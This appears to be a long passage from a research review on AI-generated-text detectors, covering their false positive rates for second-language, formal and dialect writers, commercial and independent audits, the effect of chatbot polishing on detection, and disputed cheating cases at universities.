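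In both cases the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human texts from the machine texts, and authorship may be only part of that. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) collected 1,882 Russian documents, with human texts from archives and machine texts from four families of models. A classifier given only the source of each document, and none of its words, separated human from machine perfectly in the typical test (a median AUC of 1.0000). A detector trained on such a collection could score very well in testing by recognising the sources.

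Formatting can have the same effect. When Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from one text without changing its words, the software that prepared the text separated headings from prose differently. Every detector that could process the text then changed a confident verdict of "machine" to "human". The Czech researchers had similar trouble with non-breaking spaces.

Second-language writing can become a cue in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose the human examples are newspaper articles and the machine examples are school essays written by a chatbot. The classifier may learn that short sentences and common words indicate a machine. Its training data include no learners' essays, so it will classify them like other plain writing, as machine-written. With different examples, it might learn that grammatical mistakes indicate a person, which would favor learners. The direction of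 the bias depends on the training data, which commercial vendors rarely publish.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on 135,389 documents that non-native authors had sent to Wordvice, an editing firm, between 2018 and 2025, and on the version of each that a native-speaking editor returned. They did not compare groups of people. About half of the documents were academic manuscripts and more than a third were admission essays. The firm let its editors use software to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text with it. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice.

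To measure false positives, the researchers used the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022. On the same unedited documents, the rates of the 13 detectors ran from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, as the reasoning about mistakes predicts. It lowered the rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on text from many models, from 16.7% to 7.6%. (The complete results in the appendix give 21.9% and 8.9% for MAGE, a discrepancy that the researchers do not explain, but the direction is the same.)

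More editing had more effect. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 among the fifth of documents that editors had changed least and by 0.21 among the fifth they had changed most. Author, topic and argument were the same in each pair, so this is strong evidence that both detectors respond to the quality of the English. Authors cannot know whether paying an editor will protect them, because that depends on which detector the reader uses. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation for any detector.

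The absolute rates are much less informative because of how the researchers set the thresholds. The detectors produce different kinds of numbers, so the researchers converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the Log-likelihood detector, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average log probability of −5. If these are natural logarithms, the detector flags every text with a perplexity below about 148. The human texts in the English and Czech studies had average perplexities between about 10 and 32, although with different models. A rate of 99.8% is therefore expected with this threshold, whoever wrote the manuscripts.

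A comparison with other human writing supports this. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces false positive rates for several of the same detectors, at a cut-off of 0.5, from RAID, a large benchmark that covers many kinds of text. The table shows these rates beside those for the manuscripts.

| Detector | Kind | Manuscripts before editing | After editing | Human texts in RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
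| GLTR | predictability score | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | compares probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Binoculars | compares probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | trained detector | 93.1% | 93.9% | 6.6% |
| RADAR | trained detector | 88.3% | 86.4% | 3.5% |

The first three detectors flagged manuscripts by non-native authors about as often as ordinary human text, so their rates probably reflect the cut-off more than the authors' English. The two studies may have converted scores to a common scale differently, but their rates are close. In the same RAID figures, raising GLTR's cut-off to 0.95 reduces its false positive rate from 99.3% to 0.05%.

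The results for RoBERTa and RADAR are harder to explain. Both detectors may work badly on academic prose. It is also possible that RoBERTa's output was read in reverse in one of the studies, with its probability of "human" taken for its probability of "machine". Such a mistake would make the two RoBERTa figures add up to about 100%, and they add up to 99.7%. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to quote the 93% as a fact about non-native writers.

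The absolute rates depend on the threshold, as the researchers acknowledge. The change in the rate does too, although they say it does not. Log-rank, for example, flagged every document before and after editing, so its rate would have stayed the same whatever the editors did. The changes in score are more reliable. The study also contains no machine-written text, so it cannot show whether a detector with a rate near zero would catch any.

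### Why detectors flag fluent writing

Smirnov studied the internal workings of trained detectors, mainly one that Smirnov made by training the language model ELECTRA further on human and machine text. At its default threshold, it flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles and 70% of a set of formal essays by native-speaking students. The median essay scored 99.5% for being machine-made. Chatbot text had a median score of 10.5% when Smirnov raised the temperature setting, which makes a model choose less likely words more often.

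Smirnov's explanation is that training mostly amplifies something the language model already contained. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Smirnov calls one direction in this space typicality. More conventional texts lie further along it, and both chatbot texts and polished human texts lie far along it.

Several experiments support this. A simple classifier on top of the original model, before any training on detection, achieved about three quarters of the finished detector's improvement over chance on text from unfamiliar generators. When Smirnov compared only human and machine texts of equal typicality, the finished detector's AUC on unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Raising the generator's temperature made the detector miss 86 of 100 machine texts it had previously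 caught.

Smirnov also corrected the grammar of essays by non-native writers, changing as little as possible. This raised the score for being machine-written by 0.15 to 0.21 on average, about three times as much as correcting writing by fluent native speakers did. Editing clean newspaper prose barely changed the score, so editing alone did not cause the rise.

The rise in scores after grammar correction does not fit well with the manuscript results. MAGE is also a trained detector, but its scores fell when editors improved the English. Professional editing includes much more than grammar, but even purely grammatical edits barely changed RoBERTa's scores, which already averaged above 0.9 and had little room to rise. MAGE's scores were low and had plenty of room to rise, yet they fell, so MAGE at least appears to have learned something other than typicality. Smirnov's account seems right for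 many trained detectors but not all.

A formal argument shows why typicality would be hard to remove. Suppose that a detector depends on typicality alone. Let t be the share of machine texts that it flags and f the share of formal human texts. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference between the shares of each group that fall in any one set of typicality values. Then t − f cannot exceed δ, so

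f ≥ t − δ.

If δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 60% of formal human writing, whatever its threshold. It can do better only by using some other difference between the two groups. Smirnov found that such differences exist but did not carry over from one generator to another. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing.

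Smirnov tried six families of repairs on three base models. Some erased the typicality direction from the finished detector. Others penalised the detector during training whenever its scores followed predictability, or trained it to behave the same way for every generator. None reduced the flags on formal writers while preserving detection of both familiar and unfamiliar generators. Some left detection intact but only redistributed the false positives, and one method of erasure raised the rate for formal essays by almost 11 percentage points. Other repairs destroyed detection. An adversarial method cut the AUC on unfamiliar generators from 0.76 to 0.16, far worse than guessing. Combining eight detectors did not help either. The combination flagged 19.8% of formal essays, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector.

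The negative result applies to detectors that must recognise generators absent from their training. On familiar generators, ELECTRA's AUC stayed at 0.99 even when Smirnov equalised typicality, so it had learned more than typicality. A company that retrains its detector on every new chatbot may do better than these open detectors. Detectors also differed widely at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of informal human texts, with four of eight flagging 71% to 98% of the formal essays and the other four flagging 2% to 12%.

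### Does this protect learners?

Smirnov concludes that detectors are biased against formal prose and not against non-standard English. Smirnov tested a detector on ten sets of human writing, with the threshold set so that it caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources. The detector flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native speakers and 7.1% of scientific papers, but only about 0.1% each of English learners' exam essays, transcribed African American English, and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

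At the default threshold, however, the detector flagged 46.5% of the Hinglish texts. Smirnov treats this as a calibration problem, since the rate falls to zero at the other threshold. But someone who downloads a public detector will probably use the default. Most users also lack the labelled machine texts needed to find the better threshold, so the detector they use is still biased against non-standard English.

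Detectors also flagged more learners' essays when they had to catch text from unfamiliar generators. The detectors had received extra training for fairness, but it included no learners. When set to catch 90% of the unfamiliar text, the detectors built on two of the base models flagged no more than 13% of the learners' essays, while the ELECTRA version flagged 46%.

The grammar experiment suggests a further limit. If mistakes made the detector less likely to flag the learners' exam essays, it will flag learners who write more correctly more often, since it flags fluent writers most.

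### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

Park and Smirnov's experiments show what changes a detector's score, but not how large the gap between learners and native speakers is. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), by Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues at Pindrop, a company that makes detection software, is the largest direct comparison. It used 41,743 persuasive essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12 at American schools, 10,664 of them by pupils classified in the data as English-language learners. The two groups therefore differed much less in age and task than those in the Stanford study.

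The researchers ran 16 open detectors. They used a sample of similar human and machine-written essays to set each detector's threshold at the point where it wrongly flagged human essays as often as it missed machine ones. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of being a learner, holding constant the pupil's sex, race and economic status and the essay's length and perplexity. Because even a trivial difference would be statistically significant with so many essays, they counted an effect as meaningful only if it was significant and also accounted for at least 5% of what the regression explained.

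Twelve of the 16 detectors leaned against learners, but the effect passed both tests for only four: Ghostbuster, ZipPy, one version of BiScope and one version of DeTeCtive. None of the 16 showed a meaningful effect in favour of learners. The DeTeCtive version was trained on the same collection of texts as the MAGE classifier and had one of the largest gaps, 18 percentage points. Classifiers trained on that collection seem to associate learners' English with machines, which would explain both this gap and why professional editing lowered MAGE's scores.

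The four detectors with meaningful gaps were also inaccurate. On human and machine essays from the same source, their AUCs were 0.67, 0.26, 0.81 and 0.48, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Desklib, the most accurate detector, had an AUC of 0.99 and a gap of 0.1 percentage points, and Binoculars had an AUC of 0.91 and a gap of 1 point. Accuracy and fairness therefore went together in this test. They conflicted in Smirnov's comparison of 56 detectors, but that study measured accuracy on unfamiliar generators and fairness to formal writers, so both results can be true.

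Two features of the analysis may hide part of the problem. The first is that it holds perplexity constant, which helps show whether detectors respond to anything else about learners. But if a detector flags learners because their writing is predictable, this adjustment removes the effect that harms them. The raw gaps still include that effect. The second is that the analysis averages over all learners, which hides differences among them. When the researchers divided the group, detectors flagged essays by non-White learners disproportionately often compared with essays by White learners. Race does not appear in a text, so the difference probably reflects first languages, schooling or topics.

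### Why some studies find a gap and others do not

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) reached a different conclusion about Desklib in *BAID*, a second study of American school essays. Their benchmark pairs about 208,000 human texts with AI-generated counterparts to compare detectors across 41 groups of writers. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own AI detector, but they tested only four open detectors. They used the default thresholds and reported how many human texts each detector correctly identified as human, which gives the false positive rates.

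| Detector | Learners flagged | Other pupils flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| Radar | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

With about 4,000 essays in each group, the 8-point gap for Desklib is not due to chance. Both studies drew on the same collection, ASAP 2.0, so differences between the pupils probably don't explain why the results differ. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Stowe and colleagues set the threshold using essays of the same kind. If learners' scores are slightly higher than other pupils', a threshold in the middle of the human scores will flag many more learners than other pupils, while one well above nearly all human scores will flag few in either group. A school that relies on the default setting is doing what the second study did.

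Giving everyone the same question removes topic as a confound, but the result still depends on what researchers measure. Li and Wan took essays by 2,569 students on two questions, whether restaurants should ban smoking and whether part-time jobs matter for students. They had 12 language models write as people with each student's sex, subject and level of English. Proficiency in English made a statistically significant difference to the accuracy of every detector, and whether a student had grown up with English mattered for almost all of them.

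These findings reveal little about false accusations, because the researchers measured accuracy over human and machine texts together, with 12 machine texts for every human one. If a detector caught 95% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 5% of native speakers' essays but 50% of learners' essays, its accuracy would be 95.0% for native speakers and 91.5% for learners. A tenfold difference in false positives would therefore produce only a small difference in accuracy. A gap in accuracy could also arise only because machine imitations of one group's writing are easier to detect. Binoculars, for instance, was more accurate for learners (about 95%) than for native speakers (90%).

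Only 73 of the writers were native speakers, too few for a firm comparison. The same 73 people made up the "native" category for both proficiency and language background, so the analysis could not separate the two. The results for learners are more reliable, but they concern accuracy rather than wrongful flags.

People who answer the same questions may still write under different conditions. Kirichenko argues that a rigid assignment or house style pushes human writing towards what detectors associate with machines. If learners write to a template more often than other writers, perhaps because of exam practice, a detector may respond to the template. Kirichenko varied only the instructions given to language models, so the effect on people remains a hypothesis.

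Short texts contain less evidence for a detector, and several of the gaps between groups of writers appear mainly in them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes tests that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported after the Stanford study. Turnitin found that its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum. The company tested its own product, so the finding needs outside confirmation, but it gives schools a clear reason not to run short answers through the detector.

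Basu and colleagues' results for tweets and text messages show what happens without that rule. Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of tweets in African American English, 74% of text messages in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) and 65% of tweets in standard American English. It was useless for all three, though the gap between the dialects also matters. E5-small's error rate varied much more by dialect. It flagged 3% of the standard American tweets, 29% of the African American ones and 65% of the Singlish messages. Part of the gap between Singlish and the other two may come from comparing text messages with tweets.

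The clearest case that the gap between native and non-native speakers is avoidable comes from ETS, which can train detectors on essays by its own examinees. Jiang, a research scientist there, describes detectors that identify ChatGPT-written GRE essays with close to 100% accuracy. The team then tested these detectors for fairness to both groups. Based on such work at ETS, Hao believes a detector need not be biased against non-native speakers.

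If the human-written training texts include many learners' essays, common words and simple sentences appear there too, so the classifier gains nothing by treating them as signs of machine writing. Few other users have such essays or know the questions in advance. An outside replication of the ETS work would be valuable.

Smirnov tested the same repair under harder conditions, with unfamiliar generators and writing from other sources. At a threshold that caught 90% of the new machine text, the ELECTRA detector flagged 68% of formal native essays. Adding labelled examples of such essays to the training data reduced this to 42%. Adding labelled examples of both formal native essays and learners' essays resulted in the detector flagging 50% of the formal native essays and 17% of the learners'. Adding only learners' essays raised the rate for formal native essays to 72%. An aggressive version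 of the repair flagged 14% of formal native essays but 80% of learners' essays.

Training on learners' writing can therefore work, but it helps only people represented in the training data and may shift errors to others. The results from ETS and from Smirnov are compatible, because ETS knew who would write and which chatbot to expect. A university that wants the same protection would need genuine essays from its own students, including second-language writers from each main language group, preferably written before late 2022. Before adopting a vendor's detector, the university could run these essays through it and count the flags in each group.

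## Detectors in use: measured error rates and disputed accusations

Most universities and publishers buy a detector from a company such as Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram instead of training one on their own writers' work, and they rely on the company's figures for how often it wrongly flags human writing. The companies now report rates of around 1% or lower for second-language writers, compared with the 61% average in the 2023 Stanford study. Independent audits mostly support the low rates. But the same detectors often flag people who write a text themselves and then have a chatbot polish it, which second-language writers have more reason to do.

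### What the companies report

Turnitin advertises a false positive rate below 1%, which it checked on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT's release. The claim covers only documents in which the software finds at least 20% AI writing, because Turnitin saw more false positives below that level. The software hides exact scores between 1% and 19% (MercoPress, *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools*, 2026). The claim also applies only to whole documents. Turnitin gives a separate error rate for single sentences, and this distinction confused teachers in the detector's first six weeks (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023).

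After the Stanford study, Turnitin tested its detector for language bias. It used texts from three public collections, mostly short persuasive or informative essays, and tested two lengths: 150 to 300 words, and 300 words or more. At each length it included up to 2,000 texts by native speakers and up to 2,000 by second-language writers. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025), a post on the website of the rival company Pangram, reports that the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of the longer texts by second-language writers and 1.3% of those by native speakers. Turnitin concluded that its detector is not biased between the two groups. Even with 2,000 long texts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 percentage points. The test rules out a gap as large as the one in the Stanford study, but the true rate for second-language writers could still be about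 50% higher than for native speakers.

Pangram's own figures are much lower. Emi reports that on the same collections Pangram wrongly flagged 0.02% of the longer second-language texts and none of the native ones. Across four collections of learners' English that the company kept out of its training data, Pangram wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 texts, or 0.032%. That seems significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%, though Emi writes that it is not. At a rate of 0.01%, one would expect two or three flags, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 250 tries. A learner may be about three times as likely as other people to get a false flag from Pangram, but the risk is still about one in 3,100, compared with about one in 70 for Turnitin.

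GPTZero reports a false positive rate of 1.1% on the Stanford TOEFL essays, or one essay out of 91. Emi points out that the detector labelled another six essays (6.6%) "possible AI content". A teacher who also treated that label as grounds for an accusation would wrongly accuse seven of the 91 students.

Emi attributes Pangram's low rate to how the company trains its detector. The human-written examples include social media posts, reviews, English pages on foreign websites and text in many other languages. The company also searches for the human texts that the current version rates as most machine-like and trains the next version on them. For the machine-written examples, it asks chatbots to write in many styles, including that of a non-native speaker. As in the ETS work on exam essays, the aim is to keep the detector from treating plain English as a sign of machine writing.

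### What independent audits found

Companies that sell detectors choose their own test texts, and they also test rivals' products. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave a false positive rate of 9.24% for a competitor, Originality.AI. About a year and a half later, the economists Jabarian and Imas measured a rate of 0.11% for Originality.AI's detector in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

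They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.AI) and an open RoBERTa model on 1,992 human passages from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews, all from before 2020. Four language models then wrote a counterpart to each passage. With a cut-off of 0.5, the commercial detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages, but RoBERTa flagged 95%. So the 93% that Park and colleagues found for what appears to be the same RoBERTa model probably has little to do with the writers' English.

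Jabarian and Imas also propose choosing between detectors by setting what they call a policy cap. An institution decides the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%. It adjusts each detector's threshold until the rate on a sample of genuine texts is no higher, then compares how much machine text each one still catches. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. They also try a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it, because a single flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%.

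The choice of sample matters more for learners. If a tenth of the writers are learners and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them and nobody else, the overall rate is 0.5%, which meets the cap. None of the six genres in this study is student writing, and the researchers did not identify any second-language writers, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

The most useful independent evidence on second-language writers comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* analysed 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy at an American university from 2020 to 2025. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words, and about half came from people who had studied abroad. Applicants in the first three years almost certainly wrote without a chatbot, since ChatGPT was released one day before the last of those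 deadlines. GPTZero still flagged at least one essay by 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram by 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

They say this in a footnote and give no separate rates. Going by the yearly percentages, GPTZero flagged only about 30 early applicants and Pangram about a dozen, so the study could easily have missed a twofold gap. People applying to a competitive graduate programme also write more advanced English than most learners, so the result is good news for them but little evidence of how the detectors would treat a first-year student in a language course.

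A writer's language may also affect detector scores by too little to produce flags. In the dermatology study by Wang and colleagues, GPTZero labelled 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. Du and Koga noticed that it gave this label with high confidence less often for authors in China, Korea and Japan than for authors in the United States, even for letters from 2020. In reply, Shue and colleagues suggested that some authors might already have used GPT-1 or GPT-3. This is unlikely, because few people outside the field could use those models. Isley and colleagues treat the use of such models before ChatGPT as negligible. Du and Koga's explanation, that GPTZero was slightly sensitive to fluency, fits better.

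Several audits from 2026 measured false positives on other kinds of human text. Epoch AI, a research group, used passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors, and The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports the results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a sample from the RAID benchmark. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used scientific abstracts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used archived web pages. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged. A dash means the researchers did not test that detector.

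| Audit | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | – | – |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | – | – |
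| Isley and colleagues | admission essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | – |

Tests outside the company therefore support Pangram's general claim of about 0.01%. Originality.AI's rate was more than thirty times as high in one audit as in another, so a buyer cannot assume that a figure from one collection applies to another. The choice of product matters even more. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a trial by an American writers' organisation in which the best detectors recognised every human text and the worst recognised none. The table omits Turnitin, the one detector here built mainly for universities. MercoPress mentions a February 2026 test of 192 human, machine and mixed texts in which Turnitin was right 61% of the time. That figure covers all three kinds of text, so it does not show the false positive rate.

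### Short texts

The low rates depend on text length. Turnitin set its 300-word minimum after finding more false positives than it wanted in shorter submissions. In its language test, it found a gap between second-language and native writers in texts of 150 to 300 words, where the false positive rate was also significantly above its 1% target. The company also objects that the TOEFL essays in the Stanford study were all under 150 words. This is a fair defense of its own product, which would not have scored them, but not of the detectors that did.

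Jabarian and Imas separately examined passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, and GPTZero about 3% of each. There were only 160 human passages of this length, so these percentages represent a handful of flags, but they are far above the rates for longer texts. Originality.AI returned an error for some passages, which is a sensible response to a text with too little evidence. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that the detector is more likely to make mistakes when there is little writing to evaluate.

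None of these tests of very short passages compares native and second-language writers, so Turnitin's test is the main evidence that detectors misjudge learners more often. This difference matters for forum posts, short exam answers and brief language-course exercises.

### When a chatbot polishes the wording

The rates so far are for texts written without a chatbot. After ChatGPT polished the dermatology letters for readability, GPTZero labelled 75% to 85% of them as AI-generated, whatever the writers' language background. Du and Koga add that GPTZero was highly confident about only 15% to 25%. A journal that acted only on high-confidence labels would therefore have passed most of the polished letters.

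Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, compared how often detectors flag abstracts polished by AI and abstracts written by it. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, roughly half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract to improve the prose, and also wrote a new one from the article alone. For the older articles, the detectors flagged the following shares at a cut-off of 0.5.

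| Version of the abstract, 2013–15 | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Author's abstract, polished by the model | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract, written by the model | 97% | 84% |

A flag is therefore strong evidence that a language model shaped the wording, but weak evidence of whether the model wrote the abstract or only polished it. Pangram is only about 1.5 times as likely to flag a fully machine-written abstract as a polished one, and GPTZero about 2.2 times. If ten authors use a model to polish their abstracts for every one who has a model write it, most flagged authors will have written their own.

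Karr and colleagues describe the polishing as help that guidelines allow, but their prompt seems to go further, asking for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes. An author who accepts only grammar corrections probably runs a lower risk. The study also did not test second-language writers. It does show that a stricter threshold would not solve the problem, although Jabarian and Imas suggest that a conservative cap on false positives would spare people who use AI only to tidy their language. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of the newer polished abstracts that it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%.

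Many of these flags are correct by the companies' own definitions. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human-written text that an AI has rewritten. Whether the author has done anything wrong depends on the rules. The master's programme in their study required applicants to attest that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 that they had not used generative AI. An applicant who drafted five essays alone and then polished them with ChatGPT broke that rule, but a journal might allow this. Shue and colleagues would accept a simple disclosure from authors who use AI for readability, and would scrutinise those who have it write a first draft from an outline. Du and Koga want reviewers to check the claims, data and references and leave the wording alone. Koga used ChatGPT to make the letter arguing this more readable,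 and disclosed it.

An institution that bans all AI help also needs to catch texts that are only partly machine-written. GPTZero and Pangram have a separate "mixed" label for these, but it is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted Pangram's mixed label as a flag, the share of applicants from 2020 to 2022 with at least one wrongly flagged essay rose from below 1% to between 6% and 12% a year. The rate for each essay was only 1.4% to 2.8%, but each applicant had five chances to be flagged, and a student who hands in dozens of assignments over a degree has many more.

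AI polishing can also lead a detector to flag some groups more than others, even when its false positive rates are equal across groups. Emi accepts that second-language students are more likely to use ChatGPT to improve their writing, and that enough polishing will trigger a flag. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Most of these flags probably reflect real use of AI, but they do not distinguish applicants who had a chatbot invent their reasons for applying from those who had it correct their English.

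People who try hardest to deceive are the least likely to be caught. Karr and colleagues ran the abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to evade detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the machine-written and polished versions. Pangram had still caught text rewritten by another humaniser, StealthGPT, in Jabarian and Imas's tests a year earlier, so a detector that works against one humaniser may fail against another.

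### From a flag to a penalty

Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur living in Texas, joined the executive MBA programme at Yale's School of Management in 2023. The following spring, a teaching assistant flagged one of his exams, according to the court ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. Government Technology's *Yale Student Suing Over Accusation of Improper AI Use* reports that the answers were unusually long and elaborate. Yale reportedly used GPTZero as one factor in its investigation and also cited other evidence, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1632* (2026).

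eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026) describes the hearing. Rignol told the Honor Committee that the answers came from a document in Apple Pages, a word processor. The committee asked for the file afterwards, and Rignol sent it within about an hour. It then asked Rignol to come back so that it could examine the laptop, and Rignol asked whether the next week would work. That evening the committee found Rignol liable for "not being forthcoming", without ruling on the use of AI, and Yale imposed a one-year suspension. In late November it also decided that Rignol had broken the exam rules, and imposed an F.

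Rignol denies cheating and says the detector misclassified the exam. Rignol sued Yale in February 2025, alleging discrimination and an unfair process. Yale maintains that Rignol used AI and was not open with its investigators. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to order Rignol's reinstatement, finding that reinstatement would not clear Rignol's name, keep the suspension private or change Rignol's visa status, as Law360's *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports. That November the judge paused the exchange of evidence while considering Yale's request to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). Neither order settled whether Rignol used AI.

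GPTZero's error rate has limited bearing on Rignol's case, because suspicion began when a person read the answers, and the suspension was for Rignol's conduct in the investigation. A student whom a detector wrongly flags can therefore still be penalized for how they respond, and someone who is unsure of the rules or answering questions in a second language may respond badly.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a Chinese PhD student, in 2025 after concluding that he had used AI in a preliminary exam. Its evidence was a GPTZero flag and the judgement of faculty members. Yang contested the decision in court. A federal court dismissed one suit in October 2025 but left open the option of filing again, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's list, treats the case as the clearest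 example of a court supporting a university that followed its own procedure. Such a ruling does not show that the detector was right.

Most flags never reach a court. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes how an instructor named Hahn called a student to a video meeting after Turnitin flagged a paper. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that the software had made a mistake. Turnitin also flagged most of another paper, though Hahn had discussed its outline and drafts with the student who wrote it. In spring 2023, Hahn saw the tool flag international students far more often than others. This was one instructor's impression of a few classes, and Turnitin's own test found no such gap in longer texts, but both could be right. Hahn's students may have used more AI, or their writing may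 have differed from the essays in the company's test.

Freelance writers get no hearing when a detector flags their work. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told the client that the flagged sample was her own, then dropped the matter because the job was minor. The client paid for the sample and says the flag was not the deciding factor, but McGraw cannot check this.

These cases show what can happen after a flag, but not how often it happens, because students who accept a penalty and instructors who drop a suspicion leave no public record. Both students who sued came from abroad. That could equally reflect biased detectors, greater use of AI by international students, more suspicion from their teachers, or the higher stakes for someone whose visa depends on staying enrolled. To separate these explanations, a university would have to publish how many papers it scanned, how many it flagged and how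 each case ended, broken down by language background.

### Universities and publishers that dropped or kept detectors

In 2023, Vanderbilt University calculated that a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the roughly 75,000 it had run through Turnitin in the previous year. It switched the detector off, and several other American universities moved away from automated detection in the same period. Do (2026) uses the case in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a guest post for the Higher Education Policy Institute in Britain, to argue that a score can justify a closer look at a paper but is never enough for a verdict.

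The figure of 750 is slightly too high because it is based on the assumption that students wrote all the papers themselves. It also applies to only one product. At the rate Pangram reports for learners, the same number of papers would produce about 24 false flags. Do relies on the 2023 Stanford figures to claim that detectors misread international students most often, but recent audits of the best products do not reproduce those figures. Do's advice to publish the assumed false positive rate, and to read it against the university's share of international students, holds for any detector.

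Universities that drop detectors still have to deal with growing use of AI. Do cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said in 2026 that they had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024.

Publishers are split in the same way. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, partnered with Pangram to screen submissions to its 2026 position paper track, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among its editorial assessment tools. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* tested such screening on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of several versions of language models. Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human-written abstracts, but it missed many rewritten ones, and the number it missed depended strongly on the model version. Authors who polish their papers in the same way may therefore get different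 verdicts because they used different chatbots.

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. That number had doubled by February 2023, and Neil Clarke temporarily closed the submission portal. He still does not screen manuscripts with a detector, but told NPR that some tools could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings themselves. The Authors Guild, which ran the detector trial, wants publishers to disclose their methods and always give authors a chance to defend themselves.

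## Human suspicion: word choice, names and accents

Editors who check a detector's flag by hand rely on their own impressions, as do the many readers who never use a detector. Those impressions depend partly on word choice, names and, in speech, accents, all of which vary with a person's origins. In experiments, an East Asian name slightly raised suspicion of AI use, and listeners were less inclined to believe people speaking a second language. Researchers disagree about whether an accent alone makes speakers seem less credible.

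### Word lists and "delve"

On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted that a stranger had sent him an email about a project containing the word "delve", which he called a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew more than 17 million views and many angry replies, which Ugwuanyi (2026) describes in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Several Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Another user pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books tend to use words that native speakers rarely say aloud.

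In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the Nigerian writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún suggests that the magazine may be why Nigerians say "delve" for "dive" and "panacea" for "solution". Middle-class Nigerian families collected Reader's Digest, which had a column for building vocabulary. Túbọ̀sún admits that this explanation is conjecture.

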